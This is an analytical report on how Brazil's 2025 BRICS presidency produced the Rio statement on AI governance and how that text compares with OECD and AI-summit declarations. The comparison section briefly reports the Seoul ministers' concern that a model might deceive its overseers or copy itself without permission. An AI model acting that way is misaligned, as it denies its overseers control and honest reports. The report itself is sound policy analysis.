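# Brazil's 2025 BRICS presidency and the BRICS statement on AI governance

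## How Brazil put AI on the BRICS agenda, up to June 2025

BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. On 6 July 2025, at a summit that Brazil hosted in Rio de Janeiro, its leaders adopted their first joint statement on how the world should govern artificial intelligence, with the United Nations at the centre. Its full title is the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, or the Rio AI statement for short. Brazil chose the subject, though in late December 2024, little more than six months before the summit, a Brazilian ambassador would say only that the group might "maybe" make progress on it.

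### Members, partners and the chair

The first summit, in 2009, brought together Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africa joined in 2011. In August 2023, in Johannesburg, the leaders invited six more countries. Argentina declined, according to *Climate, AI to be part of Brazil's agenda* (Abdala, 2024), while Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined. Indonesia followed in time for Brazil's presidency. Brazil counted eleven members in 2025, including Saudi Arabia, but Prensa Latina reported in February, in *Meeting of BRICS chief negotiators continues in Brazil*, that the kingdom had not yet formalised its entry, although its delegates attended the meeting.

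BRICS also has partner countries, which are formally attached to the group but are not members. The leaders created this status in Kazan, Russia, in October 2024. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Uzbekistan became partners on 1 January 2025, and the BRICS leaders' Rio Declaration (2025), the general declaration of the July summit, names Vietnam as the tenth.

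The BRICS presidency passes to a different member each year. The country in the chair picks the priorities, convenes the meetings and hosts the summit. This role matters a good deal because BRICS has no permanent secretariat and, according to *Relatório do Evento* (2025) by the Brazilian foreign-policy institute CEBRI, no clear rules on accession, rotation or governance. Each leader has a sherpa, a senior official who, according to the presidency's website, BRICS Brasil, conducts the discussions and agreements that lead up to the summit. The sherpas work by consensus, so the chair cannot outvote anyone, and one delegation can hold up a sentence in a joint text. If members cannot agree on a text, the chair can still issue a chair's statement, a summary in its own name that carries less weight.

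BRICS declarations are not legally binding, even when every leader endorses them. BRICS has no founding treaty, no parliament ratifies its declarations, and no court can enforce them against a member. The next chair, India in 2026, does not have to continue work on its predecessor's priorities.

### What BRICS had done on AI before

Most of the earlier activity came from China. On 23 August 2023 President Xi Jinping told the Johannesburg summit that members had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date" ("World and Japan" Database, 2023). The group, which had not yet been set up, would belong to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. The institute dates from 2016, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site.

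China also set up a China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center for policy dialogue, technology exchange and training. *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) cites a Chinese foreign ministry page about the center dated 23 October 2024. But the center opened in Shanghai in early January 2025, according to the city's science and technology commission in *Shanghai unveils major AI initiatives, strengthens ties with BRICS* (STCSM, 2025).

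Russia made science and advanced technology a priority of its 2024 BRICS presidency. At the Kazan summit on 22–24 October 2024, the leaders called for a central UN role in governing AI and tied this to a wider reform of the UN in favour of developing countries, according to *Cooperação no campo da inteligência artificial* (Beiriz and Rocha de Siqueira, 2025). The main political demand of the Rio AI statement was therefore not new in 2025, but BRICS did not yet have its own text on the subject. Its record on technology also gave reason for caution. BRICS had earlier proposed an undersea cable that would bypass the United States and Europe, but it was never built, according to World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*.

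In September 2024, a month before the Kazan summit, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers connectivity, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI. On AI, it commits governments to create within the UN an independent scientific panel, with members from all regions, to assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would meet. It left the terms of both to later negotiation in the General Assembly. Neither had been set up when Brazil took the BRICS chair in January 2025, so the bloc of eleven states could still hope to influence the form they took.

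### Why Brazil chose the subject

Ambassador Eduardo Saboia, Brazil's sherpa for 2025, gave the earliest statement of the aim, a modest one, in the interview with Abdala on 26 December 2024. He called AI a "disruptive" technology that had no governance, and thought BRICS might help its members agree on what that governance should look like.

Brazil made AI a BRICS priority partly to continue its earlier work on the subject. It had used its 2024 G20 presidency to discuss AI in connection with information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of the information the public receives. It had also launched an initiative on information integrity and climate change with the UN and UNESCO. TV BRICS's *Brazil places AI governance at top of BRICS and G20 negotiation agenda* presents the BRICS priority as an extension of this work.

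Brazil also had an industrial motive. Its national AI plan sets out R$23 billion of investment up to 2028, according to Beiriz and Rocha de Siqueira, or roughly US$4 billion according to Jiang. The plan includes data centres and, according to TV BRICS's *Brazil unveils AI development programme at BRICS forum* (2025), a supercomputer that would rank among the world's five most powerful. Because Brazil plans to spend on this scale and has to buy much of its compute (the chips and data centres that AI models need) from abroad, it has a clear interest in rules on who may obtain the technology. Brazilian officials were less blunt and spoke of fairness to the Global South, a loose political term for developing and emerging countries. That aim is compatible with the industrial motive.

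At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira warned that AI could have serious consequences for democratic systems if left without controls in the hands of a few actors. O Mundo Diplomático, a Brazilian news site, quotes him as asking for "adequate representation" of developing countries in an inclusive international process. He wanted the UN to lead and the Global Digital Compact to serve as the roadmap. The United States refused to sign the summit's closing declaration.

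### The concept note, aim by aim

Brazil published its plans for the year within three days of Vieira's speech. BRICS Brasil's *Concept Note of Brazil's Chairship* (2025) lists AI governance as one of six priorities, alongside health; trade and finance; climate; reform of the peace and security system; and the institutional development of BRICS. The AI section, 2.4, is less than a page long, but the timing gave it more attention than it might otherwise have had. In *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*, Patrick contrasted it directly with the American refusal in Paris.

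The note begins by saying that the world needs fair global governance of AI in which all nations have a voice, "not just big corporations". It criticizes only companies here, not powerful states. Two weeks later, Lula criticized both when he warned against a monopoly "of a few countries or corporations".

The note's next item is "non-discriminatory access to technology transfer", which means that neither sellers nor governments should choose which countries may obtain the machines, software and know-how. The note does not identify who is discriminating. China and Russia, both under American export controls on advanced chips, could read the phrase as a protest against those controls, while a poorer country could read it as a request for affordable licences. The phrase was probably easier to propose because countries could read it in different ways.

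The same sentence lists respect for human rights and international law, the protection of personal data, and information integrity (carried over from the G20 year) as conditions for an "ethical, safe, reliable, and responsible use" of AI. There is nothing more specific on safety, and no mention of the severe risks from the most advanced models that had occupied earlier international meetings on AI.

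The note is more concrete on language and culture. Systems that learn mostly from English text tend to serve speakers of other languages less well. The note treats action against algorithmic bias and discrimination as a way to make the technology reflect humanity's linguistic and cultural diversity. It also calls for data governance "for development", so that data reduces inequality and creates economic opportunities in poorer countries. The same passage calls for competition rules "adapted to the platform economy", meaning markets in which a few online companies control both the marketplace and the data it generates.

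Section 2.2, on trade and finance, has a different aim from the AI section. It calls for the Partnership on the New Industrial Revolution (PartNIR), a BRICS programme of industrial cooperation, to develop "sovereign artificial intelligence ecosystems" that suit the realities and languages of member countries. This is industrial policy, under which members would build their own AI capacity regardless of any global agreement on governance. It also rests on digital sovereignty, which members understand differently. The term roughly means a state's claim to make its own rules for technology and data in its territory and to build its own capacity. According to Jiang, India stresses self-sufficiency in computing, Russia wants domestic control from the chip to the algorithm, and Brazil would let personal data flow to the European Union or the United States once agreements protect it. South Africa,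 Indonesia and Ethiopia emphasise citizens' rights over data and algorithms. All members can endorse the term, but Jiang expects these differences to hinder work on cross-border data and shared computing.

Section 2.4 refers to "multilateral regimes" but does not name the UN as the forum for AI governance. It also contains no commitment to produce a document, whereas the climate section includes a commitment to a leaders' declaration on finance. Both gaps were closed by the end of the month.

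### From February to June

The sherpas first met under Brazil's chairmanship on 25–26 February 2025 in Brasília. By then Ambassador Mauricio Lyrio had replaced Saboia as Brazil's sherpa. Lyrio said afterwards that Brazil's proposals had "unanimous support", according to Mustafa's *Brasil leads first BRICS Sherpa meeting with unanimous support for its priorities* on the presidency's website. The members had agreed on a list of topics but not yet on wording. In his *Address by Minister Mauro Vieira at the First BRICS Sherpas Meeting* (2025), Vieira told the delegates that a "handful of actors" must not dictate rules that everyone else has to adapt to. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed a Leaders' Declaration on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Development and placed the subject under UN auspices, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil's priorities for BRICS will be peace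 and environment, says Lula*.

The presidency planned more than 100 ministerial and technical meetings between February and July, and AI came up in many of them. Finance ministries and central banks addressed the use of AI in national financial systems, according to *Legacy Social Participation in the BRICS Finance Track* (2025), by Brazil's Ministry of Finance. Labour officials discussed AI and work in late April.

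Also in April, in Rio, the sherpas held their first formal session with civil society representatives. BRICS Brasil (2025) collected the written proposals in a booklet, which shows how differently the groups understood their task. Under the heading of AI governance, the BRICS Business Council asked mainly for digital skills, better connectivity, research partnerships and help for small firms. The closest it came to proposing rules for AI was to ask for compatible frameworks across borders. The Civil Council wanted governments to use tax revenue to pay for digital infrastructure, technology transfer and AI for peaceful purposes. National audit institutions agreed to examine how AI affects public policy and urged governments to guard against biased algorithms and data.

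The Civil Council also complained that it had too little time to organise meetings with representatives from all member countries, because Brazil released its concept note on 12 February and heard the council on 24 April. Its paper therefore came largely from Brazilian debates. Brazil did open the process to civil society, but the negotiators heard only a preliminary view in April, as final documents were not due until June.

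The foreign ministers met in Rio on 28 and 29 April but failed to agree on a joint communiqué, so Brazil issued a chair's statement instead. Reuters' *Growing BRICS group shows internal rifts* (2025) traces the failure to Egypt and Ethiopia, which rejected language on reform of the UN Security Council. A diplomatic source told the agency that they objected to naming South Africa as the group's preferred candidate for a seat. The disagreement was not about AI. The footnote in the chair's statement, BRICS's *Declaração da Presidência da Reunião de Ministros das Relações Exteriores* (2025), records objections only to parts of paragraph 8, and the AI passage is in paragraphs 56 to 58.

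Those paragraphs matter because the presidency meant the document to be a basis for the leaders' declaration (Moraes, *BRICS Presidency Declaration reinforces group's commitment to climate action*). In the English text of the BRICS chair's statement (2025), the ministers call for AI governance through the UN system, help for developing countries in building AI capacity, and open-source development. They also want global governance to operate "under national regulatory frameworks" and to respect sovereignty, conditions that do not appear in Brazil's section 2.4. The three AI paragraphs keep Brazil's aim of protecting personal data but omit technology transfer, algorithmic bias, linguistic diversity and competition among platforms. They also replace Brazil's "human rights" with a vaguer phrase, "the rights and interests of humanity", although human rights and information integrity each have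 a paragraph elsewhere in the statement. Some of these changes may come from shortening the text, but the added emphasis on national rules looks more like a concession made to get eleven governments to agree.

In May the emphasis moved to industry and China. Brazil and China signed a memorandum on AI cooperation that month, which included a joint laboratory among its possible projects. On 20 May, four Brazilian ministries, China's industry ministry and the China-BRICS centre held a BRICS High-Level Forum on AI in Brasília. The programme, BRICS Brasil's *Fórum de Alto Nível do BRICS sobre Inteligência Artificial 2025* (2025), covers the data economy, training and research, and AI in manufacturing. It lists speakers from Huawei, ZTE, the oil company Petrobras and the Brazilian technology group Stefanini, and a partnership between the centre and the University of São Paulo. Although held under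 the BRICS name, the forum was close to a bilateral event, since all the speakers except officials of the UN's industrial development agency came from Brazilian and Chinese institutions and companies.

At the industry ministers' meeting the next day, Vice President Geraldo Alckmin argued for "sovereign artificial intelligence" suited to the members' languages and cultures. Molina (2025), in *BRICS approves declaration and advances sustainable industrial agenda*, reported that ministers had approved the creation of a PartNIR initiative on it. But the BRICS industry ministers' joint declaration (2025) acknowledges only a proposal for the initiative, with its terms of reference still under discussion. Ten countries signed the declaration; Saudi Arabia did not.

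BRICS made more progress on data governance than on sovereign AI. Its trade ministers, also meeting in Brasília, approved a Data Economy Governance Understanding, which Digital Watch's *BRICS conclude Understanding on Data Economy Governance* describes as a roadmap towards a fairer data economy among members. On 25 June the science ministers signed a declaration that aims at fair and inclusive use of AI, according to Souto's account for the presidency's radio bulletin.

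The sherpas met for the last time in Rio on 30 June, with Lyrio as coordinator, and spent five days preparing the leaders' texts on health, climate and AI, according to BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence*. CEBRI credits Brazil with leading the efforts that produced the AI statement, but neither CEBRI nor the presidency's account of the final meeting names the officials who wrote the first draft or specifies which delegations asked for which changes.

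## What the leaders agreed in Rio in July 2025

The leaders adopted the Rio AI statement on Sunday, 6 July 2025, two days after the sherpas finished preparing it. The official text, published on the presidency's website, opens with a four-paragraph preamble. Nineteen guidelines follow under four headings: three on multilateralism, legitimacy and digital sovereignty; six on markets, data and access to technology; five on equity and sustainable development; and five on ethical and trustworthy AI. It ends with a point on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and another on next steps.

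The guidelines cover only non-military AI, so they exclude weapons that choose their own targets and the use of AI in military planning. Advanced chips and general-purpose models have both civilian and military uses, but the leaders did not explain how to distinguish the two.

### The case for the United Nations

The leaders believe that the growing number of international AI initiatives, together with disagreements between governments, may widen existing inequalities and what they call the "legitimacy gap" in digital governance. They do not define the gap, but presumably they mean that some governments write rules that affect countries with no say in them. They want AI governance to be centred at the UN because every state has a seat there, and they want to avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs", the strongest wording in the statement.

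Good evidence supports the complaint about representation. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports that 118 countries, most of them developing, are absent from global discussions of AI governance. But it also reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and a ministry with no strategy and few specialists gains little from a seat in another UN meeting. The leaders seem to accept this, since they ask for training and "meaningful participation" as well as a UN forum.

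The leaders of the eleven BRICS countries complained about the proliferation of AI governance initiatives, which is a little awkward in yet another document on the subject. But they directed the work to the UN rather than to a new BRICS body. They also recognised "complementary" roles for regional bodies and for forums that include companies and civil society, with governments keeping the leading role.

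### Global rules under national law

In the same part of the statement, the leaders defend digital sovereignty, writing that every country has the right to set its own rules for AI, build its own research capacity, seek technological autonomy and protect its data. In the preamble they go further and require global governance to "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". The reference to national frameworks was already in the foreign ministers' April text.

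Taken literally, this puts national law above any global rule. Whether the two can coexist depends on what the UN would do. A scientific panel can assess evidence, and governments can compare policies or train each other's officials, without changing any country's laws. Common technical standards can also work alongside different laws, because two regulators can accept the same test report and still draw different conclusions from it. But a rule that every developer must test a powerful model before release would be only a recommendation if each government could decline it. Harm from an untested model can also cross borders, because criminals in one country can use a model that a developer released under lax rules in another.

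The leaders do not resolve this. They warn against "regulatory fragmentation" in the guideline on competition, but eleven governments each making their own rules are likely to produce it. They also allow governments to apply the guidelines through "either domestic or applicable international frameworks", so a country could follow the statement without accepting any international rule.

Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's sherpa, later said that BRICS members were aligning national positions and principles rather than setting binding standards, and that no common BRICS rules on AI existed yet, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva (2025), stressed cooperation, arguing in *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* that digital sovereignty need not mean technological isolation. On either account, the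 leaders were asking for a UN forum with shared evidence, training and standards, not a UN regulator.

### Access to technology, and who has it

The leaders hold that every country, whatever its stage of development, has the right to develop, use and benefit from AI. They ask for international cooperation to widen access to AI technology and "critical components", remove barriers to finance for research, and build skills and the capacity to manage risks.

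The leaders never explain what a critical component is. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but the statement does not contain the words "compute", "chips" or "data centres". The leaders also don't mention export controls, though they want to avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains".

The omission matters because compute is far more concentrated than the use of AI. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's global traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, all BRICS members or partners, led the group. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips. China had 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth.

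A few companies own most of this capacity. By Epoch AI's count, which misses some chips, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Africa has less than 1% of global data capacity, according to Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, cited by eTrade for all. He estimated that the continent needs $2.6 trillion of investment by 2030 to close its infrastructure gap.

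Compute is also unevenly distributed within BRICS. China has the second-most compute of any country, so it could supply some of the fair access the leaders ask for, even though it is itself a target of American export controls.

The leaders want "domestic measures, including multilateral development banks" to reduce the gaps in infrastructure. The phrase is odd, since a multilateral bank is not a domestic measure, and it seems to leave much of the task to the countries that lack the infrastructure. The leaders do not mention the New Development Bank, which BRICS created in 2015. Three months earlier, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had made a more concrete proposal for a shared global facility for computing power (UN Geneva, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, 2025), but the Rio statement contains nothing similar.

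The guidelines on software are more practical. The leaders encourage open-source development and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning models that others can inspect and adapt at modest cost. A country with few chips cannot train the largest models, but it may be able to adapt a small one. Later evidence supports this idea. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 closely on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers chose and cleaned the training data carefully. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also concludes that developing countries do not need trillion-dollar models, but that they must adapt AI to local languages and institutions rather than simply import it.

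Small models still need hardware, though less than large ones. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) find in *Data Center and AI Investment Landscape in EMDEs* that access to computing power, data centres, reliable electricity and fast connections increasingly determines whether a country can take part in the AI economy.

Technical standards can also keep countries out of a market, for example if compliance requires tests that only large firms can afford. The leaders therefore want public authorities and specialised UN agencies to help write the standards, alongside the organisations that already do so.

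### The agreement on data

The leaders want developing countries to have access to "quality data" and refer to a separate agreement, the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, which is annexed to the trade ministers' declaration of 21 May (BRICS, 2025). Vice President Alckmin said Brazil had proposed the Understanding because fragmented regulation and a lack of consensus on data flows held developing countries back (BRICS Brasil, *BRICS approves joint declaration for fairer, more inclusive global trade*).

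Under the Understanding, each member keeps the right to "own and regulate data" while allowing secure transfers across borders on agreed terms. Members would work towards a framework for transfers that all of them recognise. They also accept data localisation, a requirement to keep certain data inside a country, where it serves a legitimate public purpose. These aims conflict, because if one country keeps its health records within its borders, researchers elsewhere in BRICS will find it harder to train a model on them. Five of the eight mechanisms for digital transformation and data flows apply only subject to national law, so national exceptions could easily outweigh the general commitment to allow transfers.

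Some of the less prominent provisions may prove more useful. National statistical offices would explore a common classification of data, improve the measurement of data flows and work out how to value data in national accounts. The ministers want developing countries to share in the "monetary and non-monetary benefits" of data, and those shares would be hard to negotiate without an estimate of the total.

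The Understanding also provides for follow-up through a yearly session on the data economy and temporary task forces that each presidency may set up to write action plans. In paragraph 66 of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders welcomed the Understanding as a roadmap and repeated the call for a common framework that respects national data sovereignty.

### Copyright, work and the environment

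AI companies train models on books, articles, music and images, often without their creators' permission. The leaders want copyright protection against "unauthorized AI use" that allows for "fair remuneration mechanisms". They also want transparency about what goes into a model and what comes out, since an author who cannot see the training data will struggle to prove that a company used a particular work.

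Paragraph 77 of the Rio Declaration is more explicit about the subject, mentioning AI training and payment to right holders, but its commitment is weaker. The leaders only "recognize the importance of collaborating" on these matters, while respecting the needs of developing countries. Neither text specifies who would pay, how much, or whether a developer needs permission in advance. Payment could also raise costs for the small developers the leaders hope to help through open-source models.

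The leaders expect AI to raise productivity and create jobs, but also to displace workers, intensify work and threaten workers' dignity. They call it "imperative" to protect the rights and wellbeing of all workers. Paragraph 114 of the Rio Declaration contains somewhat more policy: lifelong learning, stronger social protection, and attention to women, young people, older workers and people with disabilities. In a related guideline on education, the leaders warn, unusually for a summit text, that people who rely too much on AI may think and decide less well. They propose teaching critical thinking and digital skills to teachers as well as pupils.

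In the title of the environmental guideline, the leaders call sustainability a "prerequisite". They ask developers to minimise emissions, electronic waste and the use of energy, water and materials, but the guideline sets no limits. They do not discuss how this fits with their wish for more digital infrastructure in developing countries, which would use more electricity and water.

### Bias, false content and safety

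To counter bias, the leaders want independent audits, training data in many languages and tools that find errors in AI systems. They also reaffirm the importance of ethical frameworks such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The audits are among the statement's most specific safeguards, but the leaders do not say who would conduct them or which systems would need them.

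The guideline on false content, "Stick to the Facts", covers realistic fake text, images, audio and video. It combines media education, tools for quickly flagging false information, and "clear ethical guidelines and regulations". The leaders list "incitement of social unrest" among the dangers and do not mention freedom of expression. A government that already polices speech could cite this guideline to support further controls.

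Safety is the last of the nineteen items. The leaders promise to address "both immediate and long-term risks", in accordance with national policies and security considerations. They want developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They also reserve "ultimate authority and oversight" for humans. The statement does not require models to be tested before release or serious incidents to be reported, and it sets no threshold at which a system would need stricter treatment.

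The leaders call for a "prudent approach" to AGI, but their concerns are mostly economic. They want ethical research and responsible deployment to help developing countries grow faster, and they warn that AGI controlled by "a few actors" would deepen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. The clause does not mention the risk that people could lose control of such a system. It also does not address the trade-off in widening access, which would reduce concentration but would not make a dangerous system safer and could make it available to more actors.

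### Brazil's aims and the final wording

The leaders' statement kept most of the aims in Brazil's concept note, including several that were missing from the AI passage in April. Algorithmic bias, linguistic diversity and competition returned, although the competition guideline now deals with markets in general instead of the platform economy. The guideline on false content covers information integrity. Technology transfer also returned, but in a weaker form. The leaders mention it as one interest to balance against intellectual property, and they dropped the word "non-discriminatory".

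The leaders did not restore the phrase "human rights". They refer instead to "fundamental rights", once, in the guideline on digital sovereignty, and to "the rights and interests of humanity" in the preamble. The wording matters because international treaties define human rights, whereas "fundamental rights" often means the rights in a country's own constitution. An individual also cannot easily invoke the interests of humanity against a government.

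The leaders did, however, use "human rights" the same day in paragraphs 5 and 103 of the Rio Declaration, so they were not refusing the term itself. Digital Watch reports that Ryabkov later included human rights among the foundations of AI governance that BRICS supports. The public record does not show who asked for the change in the AI statement, or why.

Paragraph 16, the Rio Declaration's main passage on AI, is a shorter and more cautious version of the AI statement. It calls the future the leaders hope for "more prosperous" rather than "more equitable", and refers to the needs of all countries, "including" rather than "especially" those of the Global South. It keeps the UN at the core of AI governance but refers three times to national law or sovereignty, and it omits the legitimacy gap, open source and critical components.

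### A text without means

President Lula was blunter than the statement he was presenting, which does not name any country or company as the problem. In his speech to the summit's second plenary session on 6 July, he warned against letting a handful of countries keep AI for themselves, or letting "billionaires" use it to manipulate people, according to MercoPress' *IMF and WB “a reversed Marshall Plan” says Lula* (2025). He said progress also required the private sector and civil society.

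In *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit*, D'Auria (2025) reported for the presidency that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the statement. She did not name any of the other seven partners.

These governments took on no burden by endorsing the statement, which has no budget, no deadline and no body to check what members do. By contrast, the leaders' text on climate finance, adopted the next day, has a five-year roadmap, according to D'Auria in *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*. The same article credits the summit with 126 commitments. The Rio Declaration has the same number of paragraphs, but not all of them are commitments, since one thanks Brazil for hosting. RANEPA, a Russian state academy that studies compliance with BRICS commitments, notes that peer pressure encourages members to carry them out, but members have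 little basis for pressing each other when a text has no dates or measurable promises.

The leaders seem to have been preparing a common negotiating position rather than a programme. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reported for Brazil's state news agency that the guidelines would shape the group's stance in international forums, especially in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development. The statement's last point supports this reading, since the leaders undertake there to seek a common position, promote the guidelines in other forums and remain open to revising them, particularly with contributions from other developing countries.

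The leaders' statement is more specific about the UN than about access to AI. The leaders name the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel and want both to start work, with a real role for developing countries. Diplomats could take those demands directly to the General Assembly, where governments still had to settle the terms of the two bodies. On access, a delegate would first have to work out which components to ask for, whom to ask, and who would pay.

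## How the statement compared with Western-led initiatives

At their Rio summit in July 2025, the BRICS leaders complained that international AI initiatives were multiplying. Rich democracies had started most of them, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 code of conduct, the AI summits that began in Britain, a human rights treaty, and the European Union's AI Act. Several BRICS members, including Brazil, had already joined some of them. The United States published a national AI plan two weeks after the Rio summit.

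### The other texts and where they stand

The oldest of the Western-led initiatives is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its principles cover fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, human rights and democratic values. The OECD is a policy organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, but governments outside it can adhere to the principles too. The principles are not legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow them, and one of its committees must report on how adherents carry them out. The current version dates from May 2024.

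The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies commit to the code voluntarily and can report on their compliance through the OECD's website (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *News & Updates*). A wider Friends Group of governments supports the process and had 66 members by March 2026, when the OECD began piloting a revised reporting system (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026)).

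The AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025 each produced a non-binding political declaration. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026).

Two of the Western-led texts are law or are meant to become law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counts 21 signatories. No BRICS country has signed. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications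 to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, already applies in part. It sets rules for companies that sell or use AI in the European market, wherever they are based. Its obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of those models since August 2026.

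### The same questions, side by side

The table compares the Rio AI statement with the OECD principles and the three summit texts that came before it.

| | Rio, 2025 | OECD, 2019 (revised 2024) | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | 11 BRICS members | 38 members, plus others that adhere | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | 27 countries and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
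| **Legally binding** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Main risks** | Inequality, dependence, bias, false content, job losses, misuse | Bias, unsafe systems, false content, rights violations | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade oversight | Digital divides, market concentration, false content |
| **Most capable models** | "Prudent approach" to AGI | No separate rules | Developers should test them | Outside evaluations; risk thresholds to follow | Refers back to Bletchley and Seoul |
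| **Compute and data** | Access to "critical components" and quality data | National policies to widen access to both | General help with capacity | Easier access to AI resources for small firms and researchers | A new platform for public-interest AI |
| **Rights and sovereignty** | Sovereignty prominent; "fundamental rights" once | Human rights and democratic values | Human rights; national approaches may differ | Human rights | Human rights; respect for national frameworks |
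| **Military use** | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The BRICS statement differs most from Western-led initiatives on the most capable models. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) raised concerns that a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, deceive the people overseeing it, or copy itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

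The Rio statement contains nothing comparable, although Brazil, China and India had accepted this kind of language twenty months earlier when they joined the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders may have had other priorities in Rio, or members that had never accepted such language may have been unwilling to do so there.

The summits had also moved away from the subject before the BRICS leaders met. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text, contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and put access to AI first among their priorities. They also discussed market concentration, work and energy, called for the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, and wanted to avoid duplication. The Paris text therefore covers most of the Rio agenda,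 to which the BRICS leaders mainly added a much stronger defence of national control and a warning about who might own AGI.

The OECD principles are more explicit about computing power than the Rio statement. They include "computational and connectivity infrastructure" among the things governments should make accessible, whereas the BRICS leaders wrote only of critical components. But the OECD addresses each government's domestic policy and does not ask rich countries to supply poorer ones. The Paris platform goes a little further, since it is meant to support cross-border work on data, compute and financing. Its nine founding members include India, Kenya, Nigeria, France and Germany.

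The UN's advisers doubted that anyone could deliver much more. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, found that developing countries, presumably not counting China, hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. But it called it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get, and instead recommended shared data, open models and a network of training centres. The report's position is a serious objection to the Rio demand for components, though it supports the leaders' preference for small, open models.

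### Rights and national control

The other clear difference concerns rights. OECD adherents agree to tackle false content "while respecting freedom of expression", but the Rio guideline on false content has no such condition. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, found a similar contrast when they compared the BRICS statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments concerned with rights on the internet. The Coalition focused on human rights and named ways to protect them, such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies. The BRICS leaders prioritised digital sovereignty and their countries' economic and political position, and gave public institutions a more active role in correcting false content.

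That comparison probably makes the two sides look further apart than they are. As Rodrigues and colleagues note, the two groups share no members, and the Coalition exists to defend online freedoms. Six BRICS members signed the Paris text, which calls for AI that is "human rights based", so they were evidently willing to accept that phrase in a document France had sponsored.

Western-led initiatives also protect national discretion. The Bletchley signatories accepted that countries might classify risks differently according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Even the Council of Europe's convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database. This choice matters a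 great deal because companies develop most advanced AI. The Rio statement goes further, because the BRICS leaders want global governance itself to operate under national frameworks.

### Testing the legitimacy gap

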